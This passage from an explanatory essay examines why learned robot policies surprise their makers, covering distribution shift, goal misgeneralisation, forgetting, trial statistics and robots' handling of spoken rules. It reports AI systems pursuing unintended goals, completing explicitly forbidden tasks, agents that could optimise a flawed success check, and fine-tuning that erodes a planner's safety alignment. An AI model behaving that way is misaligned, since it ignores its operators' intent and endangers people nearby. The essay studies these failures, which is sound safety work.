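where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. For the same 100 steps and 0.1 percent, the extra cost is at most 0.1 × u. If the teacher can put a mistake right at once, *u* is about 1. If one slip can ruin the whole run, *u* may be as large as 100, and the bound is 10 again. A robot that puts a cup down slightly crooked is close to the first situation, and one that drops a glass is close to the second.

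A further problem is that a robot's movements are continuous, so its policy almost never matches the teacher exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error of a simple, smooth policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where small disturbances die away on their own. They found that sufficiently varied demonstrations help in stable systems, as do diffusion policies and "action chunks", in which the policy commits to several movements at a time. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), long enough chunks keep the error limited in stable systems however long the task is. Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that in unstable systems, no method that learns only from recordings can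 rule out exponential growth in error.

Nearly all current policies use chunks, which Lazzati and colleagues found reduce compounding error. But the policy doesn't use new images until it has finished the part of the chunk it is carrying out. For that short time, the robot is more like Dennett's artillery shell than his remote-controlled plane, unless separate software or a person can stop it.

Developers who judge a policy by its error on demonstrations don't expect compounding error, so they mispredict the robot's average performance as well as single runs. They can discover the problem before they sell the robot by letting it attempt whole tasks.

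### Situations unlike the training data

Tests of whole tasks are informative only if their conditions resemble those in which the robot will work. For several years, researchers have compared VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes. They therefore changed the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the wording of the instructions, the tasks or the surroundings. They tested the VLAs OpenVLA, π0 and the newer π0.5, with 50 runs per task.

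Models that had scored above 90 percent on the original tasks scored zero in some of the new settings. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulation units from its usual place, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had largely memorised movements.

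*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied ten models in more detail. It varied the object layout, camera viewpoint, robot's starting posture, wording, lighting, background and image noise to build a benchmark of 10,030 tasks. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of three of the models when one thing changed at a time.

| Model | Original | Camera | Starting posture | Lighting | Background |
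|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |

A buyer who saw only the original scores would think these models were about equally good. Once the camera has moved, one still succeeds more often than not and another almost never does. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is fair for only some of them. For example, they moved the camera up to twice as far away and swung it round the scene by as much as 75 degrees. A catering firm can prevent such camera shifts by bolting the camera down, but it can't so easily keep every cup in its usual place.

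The models coped fairly well with reworded instructions, but, worryingly, this was seemingly because they made little use of the instructions. With no instruction at all, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When the instruction asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the models still tended to go for the soup. Fei and colleagues also found that two changes together lowered performance more than their separate effects would suggest, so a developer who tests one change at a time will be too optimistic.

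Training on more varied scenes helps. Fei and colleagues trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra simulated runs, which raised it from 67.9 to 79.5 percent on their benchmark. The retrained version reached 92.8 percent with a moved camera, but only 30.3 percent with a new starting posture. A year later, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent overall and 96.2 percent with new starting postures, compared with 98.2 percent in the original scenes. The kind of fragility found in 2025 is therefore not permanent in learned robots, although new viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects still cause problems.

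Even a reliable average success rate can mislead someone who cares about one task. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a test of long household tasks, changes in lighting barely affected the average, but some tasks became easier and others harder. When the researchers increased one kind of change in three steps, success fell from 73.8 percent to 55, 22.5 and finally 0 percent. The dangerous changes also differ between robots. The policies in *RoboLab* (2026) succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time under very different lighting and tolerated movements of the external camera, but they were very sensitive to the position of the camera on the robot's wrist.

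The LIBERO results all come from simulation, but tests on real robots show the same pattern. In *WLA³* (2026), a new model succeeded 81.9 percent of the time across six real tasks with unfamiliar object positions, lighting and backgrounds, 15.7 percentage points more than π0.5. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot had to put headphones on a stand with its camera in a new position. It succeeded only 5 times in 30 after ordinary training with several camera views, and 14 times in 30 with an improved method. With the improved method it also closed a laptop lid 30 times out of 30, but the lid is larger and the robot doesn't have to judge its depth as precisely.

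A change that a person would hardly notice can also make a robot perform worse. In the box-carrying task of *HAF-VLA* (2026), moving the target table by 30 centimetres lowered the average score of π0.5 from 70 to 40 percent, and that of the paper's new method from about 87 to 73 percent. Some policies do poorly even before anything changes. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a real-robot benchmark, a policy called ACT succeeded in 18 percent of runs under familiar conditions and 8 percent under unfamiliar ones.

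Distribution shift mainly surprises the deployer, who bought the robot on the strength of the developer's figures and finds that they don't hold in the canteen. It also surprises the developer if the tests were too similar to the training. The deployer can reduce the risk of surprise by testing the robot in the actual room before the first lunch and again after moving the furniture.

### The wrong task, done well

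In most of these tests, the robots failed at their tasks. A robot can also do the wrong task competently. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this, in simple video games. The researchers trained a program to run and jump through obstacle courses, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the far right.

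Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a program in new conditions earns little of its intended reward, but still acts capably and appears to pursue a different one. The word "goal" describes the pattern of behaviour and doesn't imply that the program wants anything. Unlike the programmer who enters the wrong sign in give-away checkers, Langosco and colleagues rewarded exactly what they meant to reward. But "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal.

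Sometimes the right generalisation isn't even clear beforehand. The researchers trained another program to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. In a third game, they rewarded a program for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, and when they became plentiful, the program routinely collected all of them before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

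A small change to the training levels can help. When just 2 percent of them had a randomly placed coin, the program went after the coin far more often. But a developer has to realise that the coin's position matters before she can vary it. Varying many things at random doesn't always work. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), programs trained this way in simple grid worlds still pursued the wrong goal. A method that looks for the levels where a program falls furthest short of the best possible result was more robust, though not perfect.

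Something similar happens with VLAs. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) tested OpenVLA in one simulated scene, where it often carried out tasks the instruction forbade. In 5 of 24 runs with new combinations of familiar objects and places, it did a similar task from its training instead, such as putting a bowl on the stove when the instruction was about the cream cheese.

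The trays on the canteen stove could have the same kind of cause. If the nearest clear surface was also a safe one in every demonstration, the policy might have learned "put it on the nearest clear surface". The developer's tests would show no fault as long as the nearest clear surface in each test was also safe. The supervisor would see a smooth, well-aimed movement and might not notice anything wrong until the trays were on the hob. Such behaviour surprises the developer, the deployer and the supervisor, and it can recur whenever the same situation arises.

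### Reading a policy from the inside

Developers would need fewer tests to find such faults if they could tell from a policy's parameters what it will do. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that engineers can inspect the equations that describe how a traditional robot moves and how its controller works. But when a VLA fails, they have no principled way to find out why, other than to watch what the robot does.

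The numbers inside a policy are easy to record but hard to interpret. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for every patch of the image and every word of the instruction. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a policy tracks far more quantities than the list has numbers. Each number therefore mixes parts of many quantities, and each quantity, such as what the gripper is about to do, is spread over several numbers. Researchers call this superposition.

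Researchers try to undo this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the list as a longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Ideally, each nonzero entry stands for one quantity, such as "gripper closing". To check that the policy uses that quantity, researchers hold its entry at a high value while the policy runs and see whether the behaviour changes. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that a policy can succeed at a task without forming clean, general concepts, in which case the autoencoder can't be expected to find them.

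Srivastava and Aqlan trained a simple classifier to tell from OpenVLA's internal numbers which of ten tasks the robot was carrying out. They then changed the instruction during a run and used the classifier to detect whether the robot had ignored the change. It scored 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, a classifier that used only the camera images and the instruction scored 0.87, so reading the internal numbers gave no detectable advantage. They could also redirect the robot by changing those numbers, but only at certain layers of the network. An edit at the eighth layer made it switch tasks in 12 of 18 runs, while simple edits between layers 12 and 20 failed in all 158 runs.

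Other researchers try to predict only whether the robot is likely to succeed, which would be enough for a warning. *VLAConf* (2026) derives a calibrated probability of success from a VLA's internal features without retraining it. *CalVLA* (2026) instead trains the VLA itself to give better confidence estimates. These estimates identified failures better than several alternatives did, but the robot's average success rate fell.

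Opacity means that the developer has to discover a robot's behaviour by testing, though it doesn't make that behaviour more erratic. Tests can miss rare failures. Srivastava and Aqlan note that an outcome they never saw in 18 runs could still have a true rate of up to 18 percent. By similar arithmetic, a robot that gets through 300 lunches without an accident could still have an accident rate of one lunch in a hundred.

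### Are hand-written robots any better?

Hand-written systems surprise their makers too, as the worm and the X-ray device did. Engineers can predict how the biscuit-packing arm will move, but not whether the biscuits will land in the box. A learned robot that looks for the box moves less predictably, but its results may be more predictable, which most factory managers would prefer.

This is a good reply to the claim that learning always makes robots less reliable. Learned robots may well do better on average than scripted ones in jobs where objects move about, but a figure like the 96 percent from Mercedes-Benz can't show this unless a scripted robot is given the same job under the same conditions. The LIBERO results show that the average also has to come from conditions like those in which the robot will work.

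Even so, hand-written robots mostly surprise people in situations that nobody thought of, while a learned robot can also surprise people in situations they foresaw. If the X-ray device's programmer had thought of a patient on the table, he could have worked out from his program that the device would keep moving. The catering firm may foresee a full rack, a stack of wet trays and a clear hob, and still not know what its learned robot will do. To find out, the firm has to set up the scene, switch off the stove and run the robot, preferably several times if the policy draws its movements at random.

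Repairs are also less certain. The X-ray programmer could have added a check for obstacles and left the rest of the program alone. A developer who retrains a policy changes parameters that affect all of its behaviour, so fixing one fault may cause another. Extra training improved Fei and colleagues' model under all seven kinds of change, but in *CalVLA* better confidence estimates came with a lower success rate. The developer therefore has to repeat the old tests as well as run the new one.

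## What changes when a robot goes on learning after it is sold?

A developer who retrains a policy before the robot is sold can repeat her tests until she is satisfied. Once it is sold, the robot may change while it is working, and the people who change it may not be the ones who tested it. It then matters who approves each change and whether anyone can reverse it.

### Memory and new examples

In the mildest case, the robot stores memories but its parameters θ stay fixed. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence, an American startup that develops VLAs, announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. A policy with memory acts on earlier observations as well as the latest one, so the same camera image can lead to different movements. If the canteen robot saw someone spill soup by the door, it might take another route ten minutes later. Nobody approves each memory, but clearing the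 memory restores the earlier behaviour. The developer can test the policy before the sale, although she has to test sequences of events as well as single scenes.

Fine-tuning goes further, because it adjusts θ to fit a customer's own examples. Parada says Google DeepMind's on-device model typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed body. With the same hours of data per task, its predecessor succeeded only 33.3 percent of the time on the Dexmate robot, less than half the new model's rate. Google DeepMind still gives the model only to selected testers and warns that it has limited ability to handle tasks unlike those in its training.

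Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a similar service over the internet. Customers upload demonstrations, start the training on the company's computers, and run the trained model from there. Almond, which builds a two-armed robot, used the service for four days. Its robot could then smooth the rough edges of spacers that go into the robot itself.

The customer decides when to fine-tune and when to start using the new version. In principle she can undo the change by loading the old parameters, but as Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* explains, customers of robotics APIs don't get the parameters, so they can return only to versions the company still offers. Physical Intelligence advertises that it can update the underlying models rapidly. Rapid updates suit a customer who wants the best model available, but a catering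 firm that has spent weeks testing its robot needs the model to stay the same until the firm agrees to a change.

### Learning from success and failure

Robots can also learn from their own attempts. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained a VLA of the same name to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with an expert who takes over to correct it, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish. Actions that turn out sufficiently better than the value function predicted get the label "positive", and the rest get "negative". The policy trains on both kinds of action, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the software always supplies "positive", so the policy produces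 the kind of action that tended to turn out well.

This roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks. It could also remove a particular fault. The robot had often folded T-shirts with the collar facing down, but after two rounds of 600 attempts it folded them correctly 97 percent of the time. Box assembly needed more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones in each round. The robot finished fewer boxes per hour after the first round than before it, and its output doubled only after the second.

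Physical Intelligence could find this out in time because it collects a batch of attempts, retrains the policy and then tests it. Each round starts again from the original pretrained model, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift over several rounds. People can approve or reject each version, and a rejected version affects the next only through the data it collected.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, removed that pause. Sixteen robots restocked shelves, made tea and did six other tasks while a central computer trained their shared policy on the results and sent all of them a new version every 50 training steps. After four hours the policy averaged 95 percent. On the longest tasks it scored 91 percent, compared with 68 percent for a policy that had only imitated people. An operator could take over a robot that was going wrong, but the procedure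 includes no test of a new version before the robots receive it. The researchers did limit what could change during this stage by freezing the part of the model that handles images and language and training only the part that produces movements.

Larger fleets need even less human help. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box, and their success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. After the initial training, people gave no more demonstrations or corrections and only labelled the outcomes and reset the scene. For each failure, the system took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the attempt ended and searched the successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained more heavily on what the robots had done in those moments. Different robots could run different versions of the policy at once, so a supervisor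 who knew how one robot behaved might misjudge another. But the system recorded which version had produced each action, so an investigator could trace an accident to the version that was running.

### When a program runs the training

In all these systems, people wrote the training method. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave much of that job to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. The agents first used human feedback to write software that resets the scene, checks whether an attempt succeeded, and ends the attempt if the robot leaves a safe range of positions and movements. This software then stayed fixed, and the agents worked without human intervention. They read research papers, rewrote the training code, tested the results on up to eight two-armed robots, and copied successful methods from one another.

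The resulting policies succeeded 99 percent of the time at tasks such as cutting a zip tie, but the robot had up to eight retries. Eight independent tries would reach 99 percent overall with a 44 percent chance of success on each, though these tries weren't independent, since the robot could see what had gone wrong. The ability to recover is valuable, but it doesn't help with a task like carrying a glass, which may break the first time the robot fails. The agents were also less capable with real objects than with simulated ones. All three could write a program that pushed a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two of them failed on the real robot.

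ENPIRE weakens one of Samuel's premises, that people write the rules by which a machine changes itself. People approved the goal, the safety limits and the check for success once, at the start, and the agents chose the rest. Much therefore depends on the check. For the zip tie, the check used two camera views, because a miss could look like a success from a single view. If the check had been faulty, the agents would still have become better at satisfying it, as in give-away checkers. The agents keep their code in Git, which stores earlier versions, so people can return to an earlier training method if they notice the problem.

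### Products and laboratories

Robots that do paid work already learn from experience, though mostly more slowly. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that a robot belonging to its partner Ultra packed real customer orders for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. A remote team steps in when Ultra's robots get stuck, and its corrections become training data for the next model. Another partner, Weave, uses robots to fold laundry for paying customers. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in the early training of a model, the robots needed half as many interventions per load. In these deployments, the robots benefit from what was learned when they receive a new model, which people can test before it is installed.

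Customers can now do some of this themselves, but access is still limited. Physical Intelligence opened a waiting list for its online service in October 2026. Understanding Robots cites a newsletter writer's report that the company was not yet charging its partners.

Updates every few minutes or hours are still mostly experimental. The fleets of 16 and 96 robots and the robots in ENPIRE all practised on tasks that researchers had set up. This is starting to change. The Robot Report describes a manufacturing pilot at the electronics firm Longcheer in which AgiBot, the maker of the robots in both fleets, uses reinforcement learning.

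### Forgetting

Training a policy on a new task can make it worse at tasks it already does well, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, to fit the new examples, and unless the old examples are included too, the calculation doesn't penalise mistakes on the old tasks.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) measured in simulation how much vision-language-action models (VLAs) forget when they are trained on ten tasks in sequence. When the VLA GR00T N1.5 trained only on each new task, its success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 75 percentage points in one group of tasks. When the researchers mixed in a fifth of the old data, it fell by less than one point. With 2 percent of the old data, the VLAs typically lost 10 to 20 points. Skills that seemed lost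 came back after a little retraining, so the model had kept some of the underlying knowledge.

A developer who has kept the old training data can use replay, which mixes some of that data into the new training. A catering firm that fine-tunes its robot on 200 examples of its own may not have the old data. Replay also protects only the behaviour that the stored examples contain. If few of them show the robot avoiding a stove, replay may do little to keep it away from one.

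A robot that keeps learning can lose safe behaviour even when its training method takes safety into account. In a simulated experiment in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), a method that limits unsafe actions produced a burst of safety violations when the task changed from operating a tap to pressing a button, although the definition of safety stayed the same. A second method, which penalises changes to important parameters, avoided the burst but seemed to favour safety over task performance. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns more generally that a policy that keeps performing its task well does not necessarily stay safe.

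The planner can deteriorate too, since it is a language-and-vision model. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model trained on a narrow set of harmful data. Its answer to an ordinary question about a picture then scored 95 for misaligned behaviour. Further training on harmless examples repaired only part of the damage, lowering the score to 55.

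Training meant to make robots safer can lead them to break safety rules more often, because it can also make them engage with their tasks more often. A robot that stands still rarely breaks a safety rule. Its overall violation rate is the share of runs in which it engages with the task, multiplied by the violation rate in those runs. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), training on safety data lowered the violation rate in engaged runs for all three policies tested, but roughly doubled the share of runs in which they engaged. The overall rate fell from 22.3 to 17.5 percent for π0.5, but rose from 16.7 to 23.8 percent for π0 and from 16.8 to 37.3 percent for a smaller model, SmolVLA.

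Updates can also make robots safer. In *HazardArena* (2026), adding examples of refusal to π0's training cut its success at unsafe tasks from 33 to 4 percent, while its success at safe tasks stayed at 36 percent. But nobody can tell whether an update has made a robot safer or more dangerous without testing for safety separately.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a robot has completed *n* trials without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

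(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

*Physical AI* (2026) gives the exact bounds for 20 and 50 trials. The table adds longer records and shows how long one robot would need at four minutes a trial, roughly the pace of the phone-packing robots.

| Trials without failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Time for one robot |
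|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 80 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 20 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 83 days |

Xiao and colleagues required 50 successes in a row for one task in ENPIRE. That is a demanding standard for a laboratory, but a robot that fails more than 5 percent of the time could still meet it. To show that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails. If each lunch counts as one trial, a canteen open 250 days a year would take 120 years to reach 30,000.

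A fleet of 96 robots could do the 30,000 four-minute trials in less than a day. But *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated, for example because they share a set-up or an operator, in which case they provide less evidence than the formula assumes. The trials also provide little evidence about a canteen that differs from the test site.

A more basic difficulty is that these trials measure the failure rate of one function with one set of parameters. After an update, the robot uses a different function with its own failure rate, which the experiments on forgetting show can be much worse. Strictly speaking, the count of trials starts again at zero after each update. In Wang and colleagues' fleet, each version lasted only 50 training steps before the next replaced it.

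Old evidence may still be useful after a small update, but the developer has to show that the update made no important difference, and comparing two versions takes even more trials than testing one. According to *Physical AI*, it takes about 356 trials of each version to distinguish success rates of 60 and 70 percent reliably. By the same kind of calculation, detecting that an accident rate has doubled from one to two in 10,000 takes about 235,000 trials of each. Better methods can reduce the number of trials needed to measure ordinary performance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a case where scoring partial progress, instead of only success or failure, cut the number from 80 to 18. This helps less with measuring rare accidents, unless near misses predict them.

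### Freezing, testing and going back

The simplest answer is to freeze the policy. Each day of work then adds evidence about the same policy, and the 3/n rule applies as long as conditions stay similar. But the robot also keeps its known faults and can't adapt when the canteen buys new cups.

Developers who do want updates can run regression tests, which repeat the old tests on each new version. *ROBOGATE* (2026) sets five conditions that a policy must meet before release. The robot must succeed in at least 92 percent of grasps, drop no more than 3 percent of objects and have no collisions. Compared with a baseline, it may take at most 10 percent longer and miss at most 20 percent more grasps. Such a test will catch a policy that can no longer pick up a cup, but it is less effective against rare accidents, which a few hundred clean trials can't rule out.

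A staged release gives the new version to a few robots first and continues the test while they work. If five canteens each provide 100 trials a day, reaching 30,000 trials takes 60 days. During that time, the other canteens go without the improvement, and the people eating in the first five bear the risk for everyone else.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, is easy if the developer has kept the old parameters. It is also more dependable than trying to remove one bad habit from the new parameters. *VLA-Forget* (2026) explains that unwanted behaviour can be spread across the parts of a VLA that handle images, language and movement, so correcting one part may leave the habit in another. But rollback can't undo a broken glass or an injury, and someone first has to notice that the new version is worse, which Wiener's bottle-factory owner failed to do.

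Finally, people can approve a range of changes in advance, which is roughly what ENPIRE's fixed limits do. The EU's 2023 machinery regulation also requires makers to consider a machine's planned "self-evolving behaviour" when they assess its risks. The catering firm might let the robot learn to handle new cups without further approval, but require new tests before it changes anything it does near the stove. This saves a lot of testing if learning about cups doesn't affect what the robot does near the stove. But both behaviours depend on the same parameters, so the firm can rely on this only where an enforced limit that training can't change keeps the arm away from the stove.

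## Do robots keep to limits that are given to them in words?

The catering firm wrote its rule about the stove as a sentence, "Never put anything on the stove." The firm can write such a rule in a minute and change it without an engineer. Words can also express limits that a motor controller can't represent, such as not serving peanuts to a guest who is allergic to them. Whether the robot keeps to the rule depends partly on which layer receives it. A VLA has to turn the sentence directly into movements, while a planner can first work out in text what the rule requires.

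### Telling the moving layer what not to do

Srivastava and Aqlan tested OpenVLA, a VLA, on ten simulated tasks set in the same scene. The bowl, the stove and the other objects are always there, so only the instruction determines which task the robot should do. At every step the researchers checked whether any of the ten tasks was complete, which let them record the task the robot carried out even when it was not the one they had requested.

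With plain instructions, OpenVLA completed the task in 78 percent of 352 runs. The researchers then forbade a task in 120 runs, with instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". The robot carried out the forbidden task in 95 of them, or 79 percent. It did so in 27 of 30 runs with "not", 27 of 30 with "do not", 16 of 20 with "you must not", 13 of 20 with "never" and 12 of 20 with "don't". There were too few runs to rank the wordings with confidence, but none worked well.

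In the other 25 runs the robot stalled, meaning it completed none of the ten tasks. It probably wasn't obeying, because it also stalled in 22 percent of the runs with plain instructions, when it was supposed to act. On matching tasks and starting positions, it did the task in 81 of 92 runs when told to and in 76 of 92 when told not to, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Corrections didn't work well either. In 285 further runs, the researchers changed the instruction partway through to another task with the same object. The robot followed the change in 35 percent of these runs, stalled in 57 percent and completed a wrong task in 8 percent. It followed all 24 changes for one pair of tasks and none for another. Late changes worked less often than early ones.

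### What happens to the word "not"

Srivastava and Aqlan found that the word "not" reaches the model. They trained another classifier on OpenVLA's internal numbers to tell whether an instruction contained "not" or an equally short neutral word. The classifier was right 100 percent of the time at the network's fourth layer, 87 percent at the sixteenth and 76 percent at the twenty-eighth. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

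The classifier that identifies the robot's task gave task X a probability of at least 0.73 in every layer up to the twenty-eighth, whether the instruction was "X", "please X" or "not X". If the instruction named a different task, the probability of X fell to 0.05 or less. So the model registers the word "not", but the word does not suppress the goal named in the rest of the sentence.

The training data probably explain this result. Engineers had fine-tuned this version of OpenVLA on ten instructions, none of which contained a negation. Whenever an instruction mentioned the bowl and the stove, the demonstration ended with the bowl on the stove. The rule "do the task these words mention" therefore fitted the data as well as "do what the sentence means", just as "go right" fitted the video game's training data as well as "reach the coin".

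The experiment tested one VLA in one simulated scene, and the forbidden tasks were harmless. The researchers forbade whole tasks and did not test rules about how to do a task, such as keeping a cup upright. The result also doesn't show that VLAs can't learn prohibitions, since nobody had tried to teach this one any. In *HazardArena*, examples of refusal made π0 much less likely to complete unsafe tasks. But there is other evidence that VLAs make too little use of their instructions. In the LIBERO tests, arms moved in nearly the same way when the instruction was random letters, and Srivastava and Aqlan point to an audit by Fang and colleagues, *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026).

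This suggests that the canteen's planner shouldn't pass the prohibition on to the VLA. The instruction "put the trays down, but not on the stove" mentions the stove to a system that may ignore the "not". The planner would do better to apply the rule itself and send a positive instruction such as "put the trays on the trolley". OpenVLA followed instructions of that kind about four times in five. However, the VLA still chooses the movement, and it might rest the trays on the stove on the way. Srivastava and Aqlan conclude that developers should enforce prohibitions outside the instruction.

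### Hazards that nobody mentions

People leave most safety limits unstated. A cook expects a colleague to keep his sleeve out of the flame without being told. In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned policies keep to such limits. They built 66 simulated scenarios by adding hazards to ordinary tasks, such as a hot pan beside the object or a fragile item close to the arm's path. In some scenarios the order of the steps matters, as when the robot must steady a container before pouring.

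The simulator tracks a safety margin throughout each run. For a hot surface, the margin is the distance to the hot zone minus the smallest safe distance, and the robot breaks the limit when the margin drops below zero. Each run has one of four outcomes, and the table gives the percentage of runs with each.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
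| OpenVLA-OFT | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 |
| RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 |
| DP | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 |
| ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 |

OpenVLA-OFT would have a 48 percent success rate on an ordinary benchmark, but it broke a safety limit in one in eight of those successes. ACT, a weaker policy, did so in more than one in three of its successes. ACT also broke limits more often overall, in 49 percent of all runs compared with 21 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. Lyu and colleagues infer that safety depends heavily on good perception and control, and that developers shouldn't rely only on filters added afterwards. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only four policies. A robot that breaks a limit in every fifth run would still need a filter in a kitchen, even though the test scenes were designed to be hazardous.

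Heat was the hardest hazard for both the best and the worst of the four. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded safely in 35 percent of the runs with heat and ACT in 12 percent. In one run with a pot, the robot completed the lift but spent about 62 percent of the time too close to at least one hazard.

In ten of the scenarios, the researchers also varied the wording, the layout and the images. Ordinary rewording made little difference to safety. Ambiguous wording reduced it more, and cramped layouts and degraded images had large effects. When the images got worse, the risk rose before the success rate had fallen far, so a supervisor who judges the robot by whether it clears the tables might not notice the increased risk.

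### Constitutions for planners

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov published his Three Laws of Robotics in 1942. The first forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. As late as 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build the laws into a machine because they were written in English. Language models removed that obstacle. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put at the start of a model's prompt. The model compares each proposed action with the rules. In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro judged that this broke the constitution's rule about fire hazards and proposed turning the stove off first.

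People who write such rules by hand will miss unusual dangers, so Sermanet and colleagues generated rules from data. They took ordinary pictures of homes and offices, mostly from robots' cameras, and had a model suggest something that would make each scene dangerous, such as a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator made the altered pictures. For each one, the model wrote good and bad instructions, and rules to exclude the bad ones. The researchers also used hospital injury reports. Another automatic step amended the rules to allow for exceptions and finer distinctions.

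The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark. In each question, a model is given a description or image of a situation and judges whether an instruction would be undesirable there. Its answers are then compared with people's. Amending one generated constitution raised agreement from 68.7 to 80.6 percent. The best result with a generated constitution was 84.3 percent, better than with human-written rules or none. The model still disagreed with people on about one question in six, and the benchmark tests judgement without requiring a robot to move. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for everyone, because laws and customs differ. They value constitutions mainly because people can read and change them. The catering firm can read its constitution to check that it contains the rule about the stove, but could not check this by inspecting θ.

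A model may interpret a rule correctly and still fail to identify what the rule applies to. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0 to test this. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images with a stated physical limit. For example, the robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both. The model has to point to the objects the robot may lift, and pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation.

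The three leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in the written scenarios with an average accuracy of 92.3 percent. The models tested on the images violated the stated limit between 38.6 and 75 percent of the time. GPT-5 also scored 40 percentage points lower at recognising risks in videos than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower. Jindal and colleagues found that more computation before answering helped. But the small, fast models that can run on a robot generally did worse than the large ones, so a developer may have to choose between speed and caution. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are a poor guide to what today's planners can do.

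In July 2026 Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a planner in charge of a VLA. Parada explains that it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This is much closer to the canteen planner's job than a question about a picture. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 did better than its predecessor and other leading models on two further tests, which covered following physical safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The firm also needs the error rate, because even the top-ranked planner could miss people too often for a busy canteen.

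### The same five rules, a hundred commands later

A robot at work receives one instruction after another, while benchmarks usually pose separate questions. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave planners for a humanoid robot five rules at the start of a session and then 100 commands. The robot had to keep to 30 percent of full speed or less if a person was less than a metre away, and stop if the person was less than half a metre away. The other rules covered a disconnected camera, a low battery and the edge of the work area.

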